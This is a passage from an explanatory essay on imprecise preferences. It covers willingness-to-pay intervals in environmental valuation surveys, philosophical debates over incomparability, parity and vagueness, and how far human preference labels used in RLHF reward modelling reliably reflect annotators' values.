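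Bounds avoid this assumption and can be enough to decide whether to go ahead with a project. If the five respondents represented 100,000 households, the clean-up would be worth between £0.9 million and £2.2 million a year. It would be worthwhile if it cost £0.5 million and wasteful if it cost £3 million, but at £1.5 million the bounds would not show which it was. In the Vindel River study, the estimated benefit of raising the number of salmon reaching their spawning grounds from 3,000 to 4,000 a year was between 96 and 517 million kronor. Although the upper figure is more than five times the lower one, Håkansson could still conclude that the lost hydropower would typically cost more than the fish were worth.

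She also checked the bounds against the answers of people who gave exact amounts. In almost every group of respondents, the average exact amount fell between the average lower and upper ends of the other people's intervals. This is encouraging because the two kinds of answer came from different people and didn't have to agree. But an average can easily fall between wide bounds, and the bounds don't help if everyone overstates what they would pay.

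The Scottish researchers also used the interval likelihood. Among people willing to pay something, it gave a median of about £15 in Ayr, where the median limits were £10 and £20. In Irvine, where the median limits were £5 and £13, it gave about £7.50. Taking the middle of each person's range gave £17.50 in Ayr and £9 in Irvine. For many practical purposes, the differences between the two methods are small compared with the width of the ranges.

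### Does "probably yes" mean yes?

To get an L and a U from a grid with five answers, the researcher first has to decide which answers count as a yes. Vossler compared different ways of deciding this in three surveys. The first was the survey of Cornell students. The second asked customers of a New York power company what they would pay each month for a green electricity programme. The third asked anglers in Maine how much more than their actual costs they would have paid for their 1994 fishing season.

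In all three surveys, other respondents answered with a payment card, which lists similar prices but doesn't ask respondents how certain they are. Vossler could not obtain the anglers' payment card answers. The table gives the average willingness to pay.

| | Dam releases (per year) | Green electricity (per month) | Fishing season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "definitely yes" counts as yes | $19.13 | $2.53 | $151.80 |
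| "Probably yes" also counts | $45.88 | $4.00 | $241.74 |
| "Not sure" also counts | $119.87 | $9.54 | $429.89 |
| Payment card | $42.71 | $3.51 | (no data) |

The choice of which answers count as a yes matters far more than the sample size. With "probably yes" counted as a yes, the 95% confidence interval for the dam is $38 to $56, which excludes both other estimates. A researcher who reported only that interval would overstate how much she knew.

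For both the dam and green electricity, the payment card results closely matched the grid only when "definitely yes" and "probably yes" counted as yes and all other answers as no. People who would have ticked "not sure" on a grid therefore seem to say no when that option isn't available. Vossler notes that most undecided voters also vote no in referendums. This fits Bayrak and Kriström's suggestion that buyers answer from the bottom of their range.

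If so, the interval likelihood will overestimate what people would say on a payment card. Vossler applied this likelihood to the grid by treating the prices between a person's last "probably yes" and her first "probably no" as her range. The resulting averages were $68.06 for the dam and $5.76 for green electricity, about 60% above the payment card results. Ekström's simulations produced the same kind of error when people's values were near the bottom of their ranges.

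Another approach converts each answer into a probability of a yes. Vossler tested a method by Evans, Flores and Boyle that counts "probably yes" as 75%, "not sure" as 50% and "probably no" as 15%. The average for the dam was $91 with this method. It rose to $122 when "probably yes" and "probably no" counted as 60% and 40%, and fell to $81 when they counted as 99% and 1%. The median varied only between $36 and $42. The average is more sensitive because a small chance of a yes at a very high price adds a lot to it. The median is useful for predicting whether a majority would support a charge, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the average, which is multiplied by the number of people to get the total benefit.

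These calculations assume that a person's answers at every price reflect the same willingness to pay. An earlier analysis of the angler data cast doubt on this by finding a correlation of only 0.06 between each person's answers. If that were right, people would in effect have been drawing a new value for each row, and their answers would be nearly meaningless. Vossler reanalysed the data and found correlations above 0.94, and between 0.96 and 0.99 across the three surveys. People also very rarely reported being more certain about a higher price than a lower one. The grid therefore seems to capture an orderly range for each person, although people can easily keep their answers in order when they fill in a table from top to bottom.

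The grid also supports the idea that people answer from different parts of their range when the format changes. Welsh and Poe found that the range of estimates from the grid covered the values from yes/no questions, payment cards and open-ended questions. Hanley and Kriström cite a 2001 study by Ready, Navrud and Dubourg in which the difference between yes/no and payment card values shrank once the researchers allowed for uncertainty. We would expect both results if preferences were imprecise. But the grid's highest estimate for the dam was six times its lowest, so values from almost any reasonable format could have fallen in between.

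### Checking against real payments

People often say they would pay for something and then don't when asked for the money. A common remedy is to count a yes only if the person rates her certainty above some cut-off. Loomis (2014) reviews this research and concludes that certainty scales can bring stated values down to the level of actual cash contributions.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people say they would donate £15 to a wildlife fund. Of these, 20 rate their certainty at 9 or 10, 12 rate it at 7 or 8, and 18 rate it lower. When researchers ask a similar group of 100 people for the money, 32 pay. Counting only the people who rated their certainty at 7 or higher matches this number, while a cut-off of 9 overcorrects by counting only 20.

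The researchers needed real donations to find the right cut-off. For most public goods, nobody can collect such donations, which is why surveys are needed. Researchers therefore have to borrow a cut-off from another survey and assume that a rating of 7 means the same thing to people valuing salmon as it did to people considering a donation.

The green electricity survey is one of the few in which researchers could compare a grid with real purchases. The grid answers matched those purchases only when researchers counted nearly all of the "definitely yes" and "probably yes" answers as yes. Counting only "definitely yes" would have lowered the average from $4.00 to $2.53 a month and underestimated demand. The payment card matched real purchases without any adjustment, so Vossler suggests that asking about certainty adds virtually nothing if later tests show the same result.

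That conclusion makes sense for predicting purchases, but real payments are an imperfect standard for what a public good is worth to people, because someone may value cleaner air and still leave others to pay for it. Certainty cut-offs can also only lower an estimate, since researchers usually ask how certain people are only after a yes. A person who said no to £15 but was almost as likely to say yes still counts as a firm no. Researchers who use cut-offs therefore treat doubt as a sign of exaggeration, whereas an imprecision interval includes both amounts a person might be willing to pay and amounts she might refuse.

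### When the range does not depend on the good

Measuring people's uncertainty carefully is of little use if they are valuing something other than what the researcher described. The Scottish survey asked people what they had in mind when they stated the most they were sure they would pay. Only 276 of the 783 (35%) said they were thinking of improvements at their local beach, which was the intended answer. Another 24% were thinking of all Scottish beaches, 24% were thinking of the environment in general, and 17% were not sure.

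This may help explain why values often vary so little with the size of an improvement, as Dubourg and colleagues found with road safety. In the salmon survey, people would pay almost as much for an increase to 4,000 fish a year as for an increase to 9,000. Håkansson suggests this is because most of the value came from people who don't use the river. If they mainly want the wild salmon to survive, they may not care much how many there are.

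Imprecision is another possible explanation. If someone would pay between £20 and £60 for a small reduction in risk and between £30 and £90 for a larger one, she could answer £50 to both questions without contradicting anything she was sure of, even though her range is higher for the larger reduction. Researchers can test this by asking for both ends of the range and comparing them across improvements of different sizes. If the ends don't differ between sizes either, imprecision cannot be the explanation, because even the amounts people are sure about don't depend on how much they get.

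The limits of the range may also depend on where the questions start. When an interviewer works up from £1 and down from £125, respondents may say "not sure" too early in both directions, which would make the range look wider than it is. Hanley and Kriström could not test for this effect because every interview used the same starting amounts.

### What else could "not sure" mean?

Critics can object that people often answer "not sure" for reasons other than imprecise preferences. Some may be protesting, for example because they think polluters should pay for cleaning up a beach. Others may not want to think about the question, or may doubt that the project will work.

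Protest is unlikely to explain a typical range. A person who objects to paying at all is more likely to refuse every amount than to say that she would definitely pay £10 and become unsure only at £13. Protest is a more serious problem for the many people in Scotland whose upper limit was zero, since some of them may have valued cleaner water but objected to paying for it through their water bills. Researchers can ask people who refuse every amount why they did so, but must still decide which reasons to treat as protests.

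Low effort is harder to rule out. Håkansson cites a 2006 study by Vossler and McKee suggesting that offering people a way to express uncertainty encourages them to use it. She thinks her format may avoid this, because people state their value and their doubt in a single answer instead of giving a value and then rating their certainty. But she accepts that her format might also encourage people to state wider intervals than their doubt justifies, and that nobody had yet tested this.

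There is some evidence that the ranges reflect real differences between people. In Scotland, the gap between the two limits was about 7p smaller for each year a person had lived in the area. This fits the idea that people become surer of a good's value as they get to know it, and careless answers would not obviously produce the same pattern. However, the effect was small, and long-term residents may differ from newcomers in other ways. The gap was larger for people with higher incomes, who can afford to consider a wider range of amounts.

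Doubt about the project is the most difficult problem, because a person can have it even if her preferences are precise. She might value clean water at exactly £20 a year and dirty water at nothing, but be unsure whether the project will work. Hanley and Kriström also suggest that people may leave a gap because their answer depends on future circumstances, such as whether other clean beaches will be nearby and how much visiting them will cost. Whatever happened, they would agree to pay amounts below the gap and refuse to pay amounts above it, but they would prefer to wait before deciding about amounts within it.

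If this is right, the width of the gap depends both on how uncertain people are and on how much they want to keep their options open. A survey could separate some of these causes by repeating the question and telling people to treat the outcome as certain. For example, researchers could ask a woman who is unsure about £15 to suppose that the water will definitely meet the standard and that no other beach nearby will improve. If she is still unsure, her doubt is more likely to be about what clean water is worth to her.

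## Is the range ignorance of a true value, or is there no true value to find?

Experiments cannot fully settle this question, because someone could have a preference that never shows up in anything she says or does. But researchers can test some consequences of each answer.

The woman in the earlier example could know exactly how clean the bathing water would be and still be unsure whether the improvement is worth £15 a year to her. On the ignorance view, there is a fact about whether she prefers the cleaner water or the £15, and her imprecision interval shows how poorly she knows it. On the indeterminacy view, no such fact exists for amounts inside the interval.

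Philosophers in this debate mostly ask which option is better rather than which one a person prefers. The answers can differ. For example, a smoker may be torn about quitting even though quitting is clearly better for him. The philosophers' arguments apply most directly to preferences when the person's own attitude determines the answer, as it does when the question is which of two drinks she likes more.

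### The case for ignorance

Someone choosing between two flats may make lists, ask her friends, visit both again and eventually feel that she has found out which one she wanted all along. If she had no preference to discover, it is hard to see what she was still trying to work out once she knew everything about the flats. The discovered preference hypothesis in economics makes a similar assumption. The philosopher Donald Regan holds that one of two options must be better or the two must be equally good, even when nobody can tell which.

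But people often want advice about the options rather than about themselves. A friend who has lived near one of the flats can describe the noise, and that is useful on either view. Advice seems to help less once the person knows the facts. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, discuss Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who had to choose between joining the resistance in England and looking after his elderly mother. They argue that friends or experts could not have told him whether patriotic duties mattered more than duties to a parent.

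*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) describes a case where ignorance seems impossible. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a warm, fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first one, but still not better than the coffee, so the two drinks did not taste equally good either. Anyone who insists that one tasted better, or that they tasted equally good, has to believe in a fact about her own taste that she cannot know. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she had savoured the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang replies that the example also works with two dresses seen side by side.

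This is convincing for simple matters of taste, but less so for the goods in contingent valuation surveys. Nobody can sample a larger salmon run before valuing it, and people may be wrong about how much they would care.

Feeling that one has found out what one wanted is also weak evidence, because making up one's mind could feel the same. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, the philosopher John Broome describes Chang's idea that people can create reasons for themselves by making commitments. If Sartre's student commits himself to his mother, he gains a new reason to stay with her. Looking back, he could easily believe he had wanted to stay from the start.

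### What might "not sure" feel like?

Cubitt and colleagues suggest two reasons someone might tick "not sure". She may expect that her choice would vary if she faced it several times, or she may feel that she lacks decisive reasons either way. To illustrate the second, they imagine asking people in December 2014 whether they are sure that François Hollande is President of France. Someone who remembers him taking office can be sure, but someone who only recognizes the name may not know whether he is president or prime minister, or French or Dutch.

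Both explanations are compatible with either view. A person's choices might vary because she keeps misjudging a fixed preference, or because she doesn't have one. Similarly, the person who is unsure about Hollande lacks information and could look up the answer, whereas someone who knows everything about two flats can't look up which she prefers, and may have many reasons on both sides that don't settle it.

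Researchers could at least check how well people foresee their own variability. For example, they could ask participants how often they would take the lottery if they faced the same row of the response table ten times, then compare the answers with the widths of the participants' intervals. Cubitt and colleagues did not collect such predictions, but suggest doing so in future research.

### Arguments that there is no fact

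In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) considered completeness perhaps the most questionable assumption in utility theory. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances were reversed, but be unwilling to say at exactly what odds she would switch. Other choices may be too complex for her to judge, or so hypothetical that she will never face them. Aumann doubted that rationality required her to rank such options.

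This is mainly an argument about what we can reasonably demand of people. They may still have hidden preferences, just as a difficult sum has an answer before anyone works it out. The best-known objection is that people with incomplete preferences can make a sequence of trades that leaves them worse off (discussed below).

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose that neither a career in law nor one in philosophy is better for someone, and that an extra $1,000 would improve the legal career without making it better than the philosophical one. By the small-improvement test, the original careers are not equally good, because if they were, the improved legal career would be better than the philosophical one. The two careers are therefore incommensurable.

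Regan raised the best-known objection, that one career may have been slightly better from the start and we couldn't tell. Chang calls it powerful, but thinks it becomes less plausible when people have examined the options closely. She imagines a university committee that has studied two philosophers' work in great detail and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Anyone who holds that one must have shown more, or that both showed exactly the same amount, needs to explain why careful judges so often conclude otherwise.

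Raz also thought that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them properly. Part of being married, for example, is not regarding time with one's spouse as something to exchange for money. Such a refusal differs from imprecision, because a person who would refuse every offer is not unsure about any of them.

**Chang.** Chang agrees that options can be neither better, worse nor equally good, but she denies that this always makes them incomparable. Some of them are related in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her argument has five steps:

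1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart was clearly more creative.
3. A chain of imaginary sculptors connects Talentlessi with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect.
4. Such a small difference cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable with him.
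5. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

Elson's (2014) *Heaps and Chains* argues that Chang's chaining argument resembles a familiar fallacy. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so it seems to follow that someone with £1 million is not rich. The reasoning fails because "rich" is vague. If "comparable" is vague too, sculptors could become incomparable with Mozart somewhere along the chain without an exact point where this happens. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that cases like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline. Elson replies that Mozart and Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable even if the boundary of incomparability is blurred.

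Chang also accepts that step 4 does not always hold. Suppose one policy gives Ann a well-being of 10 and Bob 9, while another gives Ann 9 and Bob 10. If nobody can weigh Ann's well-being against Bob's, the policies are incomparable. If the second policy instead gave Ann 10, it would be better than the first, so a small change would have made incomparable options comparable. Chang limits her argument to cases where people can trade off one quality against another.

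If Chang is right, a lottery could be on a par with every amount in a person's imprecision interval. This would not mean that the lottery's value is a range. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that representing values as intervals is incompatible with parity.

Broome thinks that these cases involve nothing more than vagueness. Pure red is definitely redder than a particular reddish orange, and a bluish purple is definitely less red than that orange, but some colours between the red and the purple are borderline cases of being redder than it. In the same way, £25 might be a borderline case of being better than a lottery. Broome uses an account of vagueness on which there are many ways to make a vague word exact, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If the acceptable ways to make "what the lottery is worth" exact range from £23 to £27, the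 lottery is definitely worth more than £20, but it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that it is worth more than £25.

Broome originally argued that this leaves no room for any other kind of incomparability. Suppose there were a range of amounts that were definitely neither better nor worse than the lottery, nor equally good. Because "better" is vague, the range would have blurred edges. If £26 were on the upper edge, the lottery would definitely not be better than £26, but it would be unclear whether £26 was better than the lottery. Broome thought this difference was enough to make £26 definitely better, so it could not be on a blurred edge. He called the assumption behind this step the collapsing principle.

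Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, argued that the principle was dubious, and Elson later found a counterexample that Broome accepts. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, so France must be definitely large. Applied to France and China, the principle implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also challenged Broome's conclusion, with a model in which vagueness exists alongside other kinds of incommensurability.

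Broome still prefers vagueness, partly because it comes in degrees. Both £24 and £26 may be borderline cases, but £26 is closer to being definitely better than the lottery. That difference would be harder to explain if both amounts were incomparable with the lottery. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view, without using the collapsing principle.

Chang's main objection is that people can settle a vague question by decree. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But someone who arbitrarily declares that banking is a better career than interior design has not answered her question. The objection seems stronger for careers than for small sums of money. A person who decides to treat a lottery as worth £24 may well feel that nothing important remains open.

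### What the views imply about the interval

| | Ignorance | Incomparability or parity | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the edges sharp? | The preference switches at one exact amount, and the edges show where the person's knowledge runs out | They may be sharp or blurred | They are blurred |
| Can a fully informed person narrow the interval? | Yes, by learning more about her preferences | Only by forming new preferences | Only by making her preferences more exact |
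| Does regret make sense? | Yes, if she chose the option she liked less | Not because of the choice itself | Yes, to some degree |
| Can a single choice inside the interval be mistaken? | Yes | No | Not definitely |

Suppose the respondent with the £35/£17 lottery sells it for £24.50. If the lottery has a hidden value to her of £26, she has made a mistake that costs her £1.50, although she had no way of knowing. If the lottery and £24.50 are incomparable or on a par, she has made no mistake. On the vagueness view, it is unclear whether she has made a mistake, and she has more reason for regret the closer the amount is to the bottom of her interval.

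Measured intervals cannot show whether the range has sharp edges, because the response table makes people draw a line between two rows even if their doubts increase gradually. A finer scale of confidence would not settle whether there is a true value, because someone guessing at a hidden exact value would also become gradually less confident as the amounts approached it.

### Buying high and selling low

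Incomplete preferences seem to expose people to losses. The same respondent is unsure about amounts from £23.50 to £26.50, so she might buy the lottery for £26 and then sell it for £24. She would not be sure that either trade was bad, but she would be £2 poorer, and someone could offer her the same trades again.

This resembles a money pump, a series of trades that exploits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, arguments based on such trades are meant to show that people who violate some supposed requirement of rationality could end up paying for something they could have kept for free. But a person with circular preferences accepts each trade because she prefers what she is getting, whereas an unsure person has no such reason and could refuse.

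The economist Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, bases his reply on this difference. He agrees that people who choose arbitrarily when they have no preference put their goals at risk, but says they can remove the danger by keeping what they already have. If the respondent trades only when she is sure, she will buy the lottery only for £23 or less and sell it only for £27 or more, so she can never lose money by buying it and then selling it. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, also considers it reasonable for people to stick with the status quo when their options are incommensurate.

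Her choices may still look inconsistent. If she has £24, she will keep it rather than buy the lottery, but if she has the lottery, she will refuse to sell it for £26. An observer might conclude that she likes £24 at least as much as the lottery, and the lottery at least as much as £26. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, defends such patterns as rational. Such patterns would also produce a gap between buying and selling values. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses incomplete preferences to explain why people favour the status quo and postpone choices.

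If the ignorance view is correct, someone who follows Mandler's rule can miss a gain without knowing it. For example, if the lottery is really worth £26 to her, she misses a gain of £2 when she refuses to buy it for £24. She misses no such gain if the lottery has no exact value to her. The rule also doesn't help with a choice that has no status quo, such as choosing a first job, although it can protect her once she has chosen.

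Broome thinks vagueness can explain what is wrong with the original trades. Whatever exact value we give the lottery, it is either less than £26, so the respondent paid too much, or more than £24, so she sold for too little. At least one of the trades was therefore a mistake, even if there is no fact about which. The same reasoning applies if the lottery has a hidden exact value.

Chang disagrees that such a sequence must involve a mistake. Suppose someone chooses interior design over banking, then leaves it for a banking job identical to the first but without the year-end bonus. She has ended up with a worse job than the one she turned down, but Chang regards this as part of being free to change direction and sees no irrationality to regret. This view is more persuasive for careers, which people may spend years in before changing their minds, than for two trades a minute apart.

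Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that people have a reason to settle on exact values or adopt a rule such as Mandler's, not that they had exact values all along. Someone who has an exact value but doesn't know it, and so guesses at each step, could lose the same £2.

### What could behaviour show?

The most useful test is whether a person's answers converge. If she has an exact value to discover, different advisers, starting numbers and procedures should eventually lead her to the same amount. The evidence so far gives little support for convergence, since irrelevant prices still affected people's valuations after eight rounds of trading. But defenders of the ignorance view can always reply that people needed more experience or a different kind of experience.

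Researchers could also test whether people follow Mandler's rule. They could measure each person's interval for a lottery, give half of the participants the lottery and the other half cash, and offer them trades. People who follow the rule would keep what they had when the price was inside their interval, and trade only when it was outside the interval and in their favour. The test would show how people deal with doubt but not what causes it, because a cautious person with a hidden value might do the same.

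Paying to postpone a choice is similarly ambiguous. Danan and Ziegelmeyer treated it as a sign of incomplete preferences, but a person who thinks she has a preference she hasn't yet discovered has at least as good a reason to pay for more time.

Some evidence seems decisive only because of how researchers define a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count a person's attraction to an option as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable period and when irrelevant details change. By this definition, many preferences are clearly incomplete. They cite an experiment about two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When 104 people chose between the programmes, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people stated a figure that would make the two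 programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. Someone who believes in hidden preferences can accept these results and say that at least one of the questions produced biased answers.

It would be even harder to distinguish incomparability, parity and vagueness by behaviour, because all three allow the same sure comparisons and the same hesitation in between. If people gradually chose the money more often as the amount rose, that would fit Broome's idea of degrees, but random variation could produce the same pattern on any of the views. Researchers can measure how often people regret their choices, but they can't measure whether the regret is justified.

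The answer still matters for policy. If a survey respondent has an exact value she doesn't know, a wide range is a measurement problem, and better information might reduce it. If she has no exact value, the range is a complete answer. Mandler points out that a cost-benefit test may then approve many different levels of environmental quality, because people say a little more pollution would harm them far more than a little less would benefit them. He criticizes economists for avoiding this problem by using the smallest values people report, which biases their advice against public goods.

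## Which preference labels carry information about a person's values?

The labels that reveal most about a person's values are probably the ones she would give again on another day and in another format. In standard theory, choices between options she values almost equally are instead the most informative, which is right if people have exact preferences and report them with some noise. But if people are unsure about these choices, their answers may mostly reflect how the question was asked.

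Developers use preference labels to train language models such as ChatGPT. An annotator, often a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses and says which is better. Her answer is a preference label. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses to predict which one people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. They call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

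The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is a logistic function of the difference in scores. A wins 50% of the time if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1, and 95% if it leads by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The model applies the error reading of preference reversals to text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it assumes that each response has a latent strength, which people's labels reflect with some noise.

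### Why close calls look valuable

Suppose A beats B with probability p, and we increase A's lead in score by 0.1. If the two were evenly matched, p rises from 50% to 52.5%. If A was already winning 99% of the time, p rises only to 99.1%. Labels for the evenly matched pair are therefore much more sensitive to small differences in scores.

They are also noisier, but the extra sensitivity outweighs the noise. The sensitivity of p to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), and so is the variance of a single label. The information in a label is the sensitivity squared, divided by the variance:

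[p(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

This peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one label for a 50% pair gives about as much information as 25 labels for a 99% pair. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

Shen and colleagues used the formula to decide which pairs to label. Picking only the closest calls worked less well than also looking for pairs that differed in many ways, so that the labels covered a wide variety of responses. But existing reward models stood in for the annotators, so every response had an exact score by construction. The experiments are a good guide to learning from judges with exact values, but they didn't test whether people's values are exact.

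### One pair, two formats

One prompt in MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the two responses to this prompt as an example of a difference in length. One lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that the choice depends on the person's taste.

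An annotator can have something like an imprecision interval even though she doesn't value the responses in money. If we gradually improved the long response from useless to superb, there would be a range of quality where she was unsure which response was better.

Suppose we ask her 100 times to choose between the two responses and 100 times to rate each one separately, and she never remembers her earlier answers. When she rates them, the response with the higher rating counts as the winner. The figures below are invented.

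| | She has a precise preference and reports it with noise | The pair is inside her imprecision interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short response wins when she chooses | 55% | 80% |
| Short response wins when she rates | 55% | 30% |
| Short response wins overall | 55% | 55% |
| Its lead in score, from choices | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Its lead in score, from ratings | 0.20 | −0.85 |

In the second case, the long response looks padded beside the short one, but she credits it for thoroughness when she reads it alone. The two cases would look identical in a dataset that pooled both formats. Separating the formats reveals the difference, because the gap between them is 50 percentage points in the second case, and chance would typically produce a gap of only about 7.

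More labels help in the first case because they bring the estimate closer to the annotator's true preference. In the second, they only measure more precisely how each format affects her. If the dataset contained three choices for every rating, the short response would win 67.5% of the time and its estimated lead would rise from 0.20 to 0.73, even though the annotator hadn't changed.

A person's doubt about which of two responses is better is information about her values. Neither response is clearly better to her, so their scores should not be far apart, but a forced choice doesn't record her doubt.

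If we replace the long response with one that only discusses bracelets, she picks the short response 98% of the time in both formats. By the formula, each of these labels contains about a thirteenth as much information as a label for the original pair. On the imprecision reading, though, they are better evidence of her values, because this comparison belongs to her stable core. They are also unsurprising, and a reward model trained only on such pairs would have little basis for choosing between two good responses.

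Even if her values are exact, we can't determine the short response's true lead from these labels alone. It could be 0.27, the midpoint of 1.39 and −0.85, with each format biasing her answers by 1.12 in opposite directions. But other true values would fit the labels equally well with different biases. To choose between them, we would need some reason to trust one format more than the other.

A close call still carries some information about an annotator's values if the annotator's leaning persists when the format changes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They object to treating this person like someone who has no preference, or whose answers depend on the wording or the order of the responses.

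### Would people give the same label again?

Most datasets cannot show which labels carry information about a person's values, because the same person rarely judges the same response twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that include repeated or very similar items, although people gave scores from 0 to 100 instead of comparing responses. In PRISM, a person's two scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 cases, but the prompts were less alike. One PRISM annotator scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

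Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the content was identical. They classified 57% as non-attitudes (answers from people with no real opinion) and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly have an opinion about. An annotator might also have used the scale differently each time, which would change her scores without changing which of two responses she preferred.

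*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

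We would expect this pattern if people were less sure about the close calls, but a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The test also counted a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to agree, although such a change is hardly a contradiction. A quarter of the "much better" judgments did not recur, which is more worrying for the idea of a stable core. As in the 1971 experiment with bets, people may be unsure even of their strong preferences.

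Changing the format is a harder test than repeating the question. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave the same result for only 41% of pairs, but in most of the mismatches, one format showed a preference and the other showed "equal".

| Result of the two formats | Share of pairs |
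|---|---|
| Same response preferred in both | 27% |
| Equal in both | 13% |
| Equal in one, a preference in the other | 45% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14% |

When ratings and choices both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The responses in these inconsistent pairs were closer in perceived quality, which is expected whether the inconsistency comes from error or imprecision. But the ratings and choices may have come from different people, so some of these reversals could be disagreements between annotators.

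Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, avoided this problem by having the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they compared paintings (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they rated them (0.697). This favours comparisons, at least for paintings, but it does not prove that comparisons come closer to what the experts value, because people can also agree when a format draws everyone's attention to the same features.

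In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people compare responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences during the task. That may be true, but the swaps are weak evidence for it, because participants could no longer see both responses. A person can forget which response she picked and still pick it again when she sees the two side by side.

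### One person's doubt or a disagreement between people?

Some researchers train on the share of annotators who preferred each response, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which leaves out ties. A 50% share could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were sure of A and half were sure of B. Let p_i be the chance that person i chooses A, and let p be the average of these chances. Then

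p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The first term on the right measures how inconsistent individuals are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another.

| | Everyone is unsure | Two groups are sure of opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for A | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people give the same label | 50% | 50% |
| One person gives the same label twice | 50% | 100% |

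Only the last row distinguishes the two cases, so researchers need repeated answers from the same people. In the second case, every label carries a lot of information about the person who gave it, but averaging the labels hides this.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which every annotator's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of the pairs and attributed most of the disagreements to unclear prompts or to taste, such as how much detail people like. They conclude that the disagreements are not simple noise.

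This is plausible, but one person can also be torn between two responses when there is a good reason to prefer each. The annotators did not repeat their judgments, so we cannot tell how many would have stuck to their answers. The pairs most likely to reflect real disagreement are the 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 for which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

An annotator's strong preference is only a weak sign that others share it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withheld one annotator's judgment in a later dataset, HelpSteer3, and tried to predict it from the other annotators' judgments. The withheld judgment agreed with the others only 3.65 percentage points more often when the evidence from their stated preferences was strong than when it was weak.

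Agreement among annotators is more useful for predicting what people in general will prefer. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model that used agreement among four annotators as a measure of preference strength was 3 percentage points more accurate on a standard test. However, four annotators who agree might all only mildly prefer the same answer.

### How could developers collect better labels?

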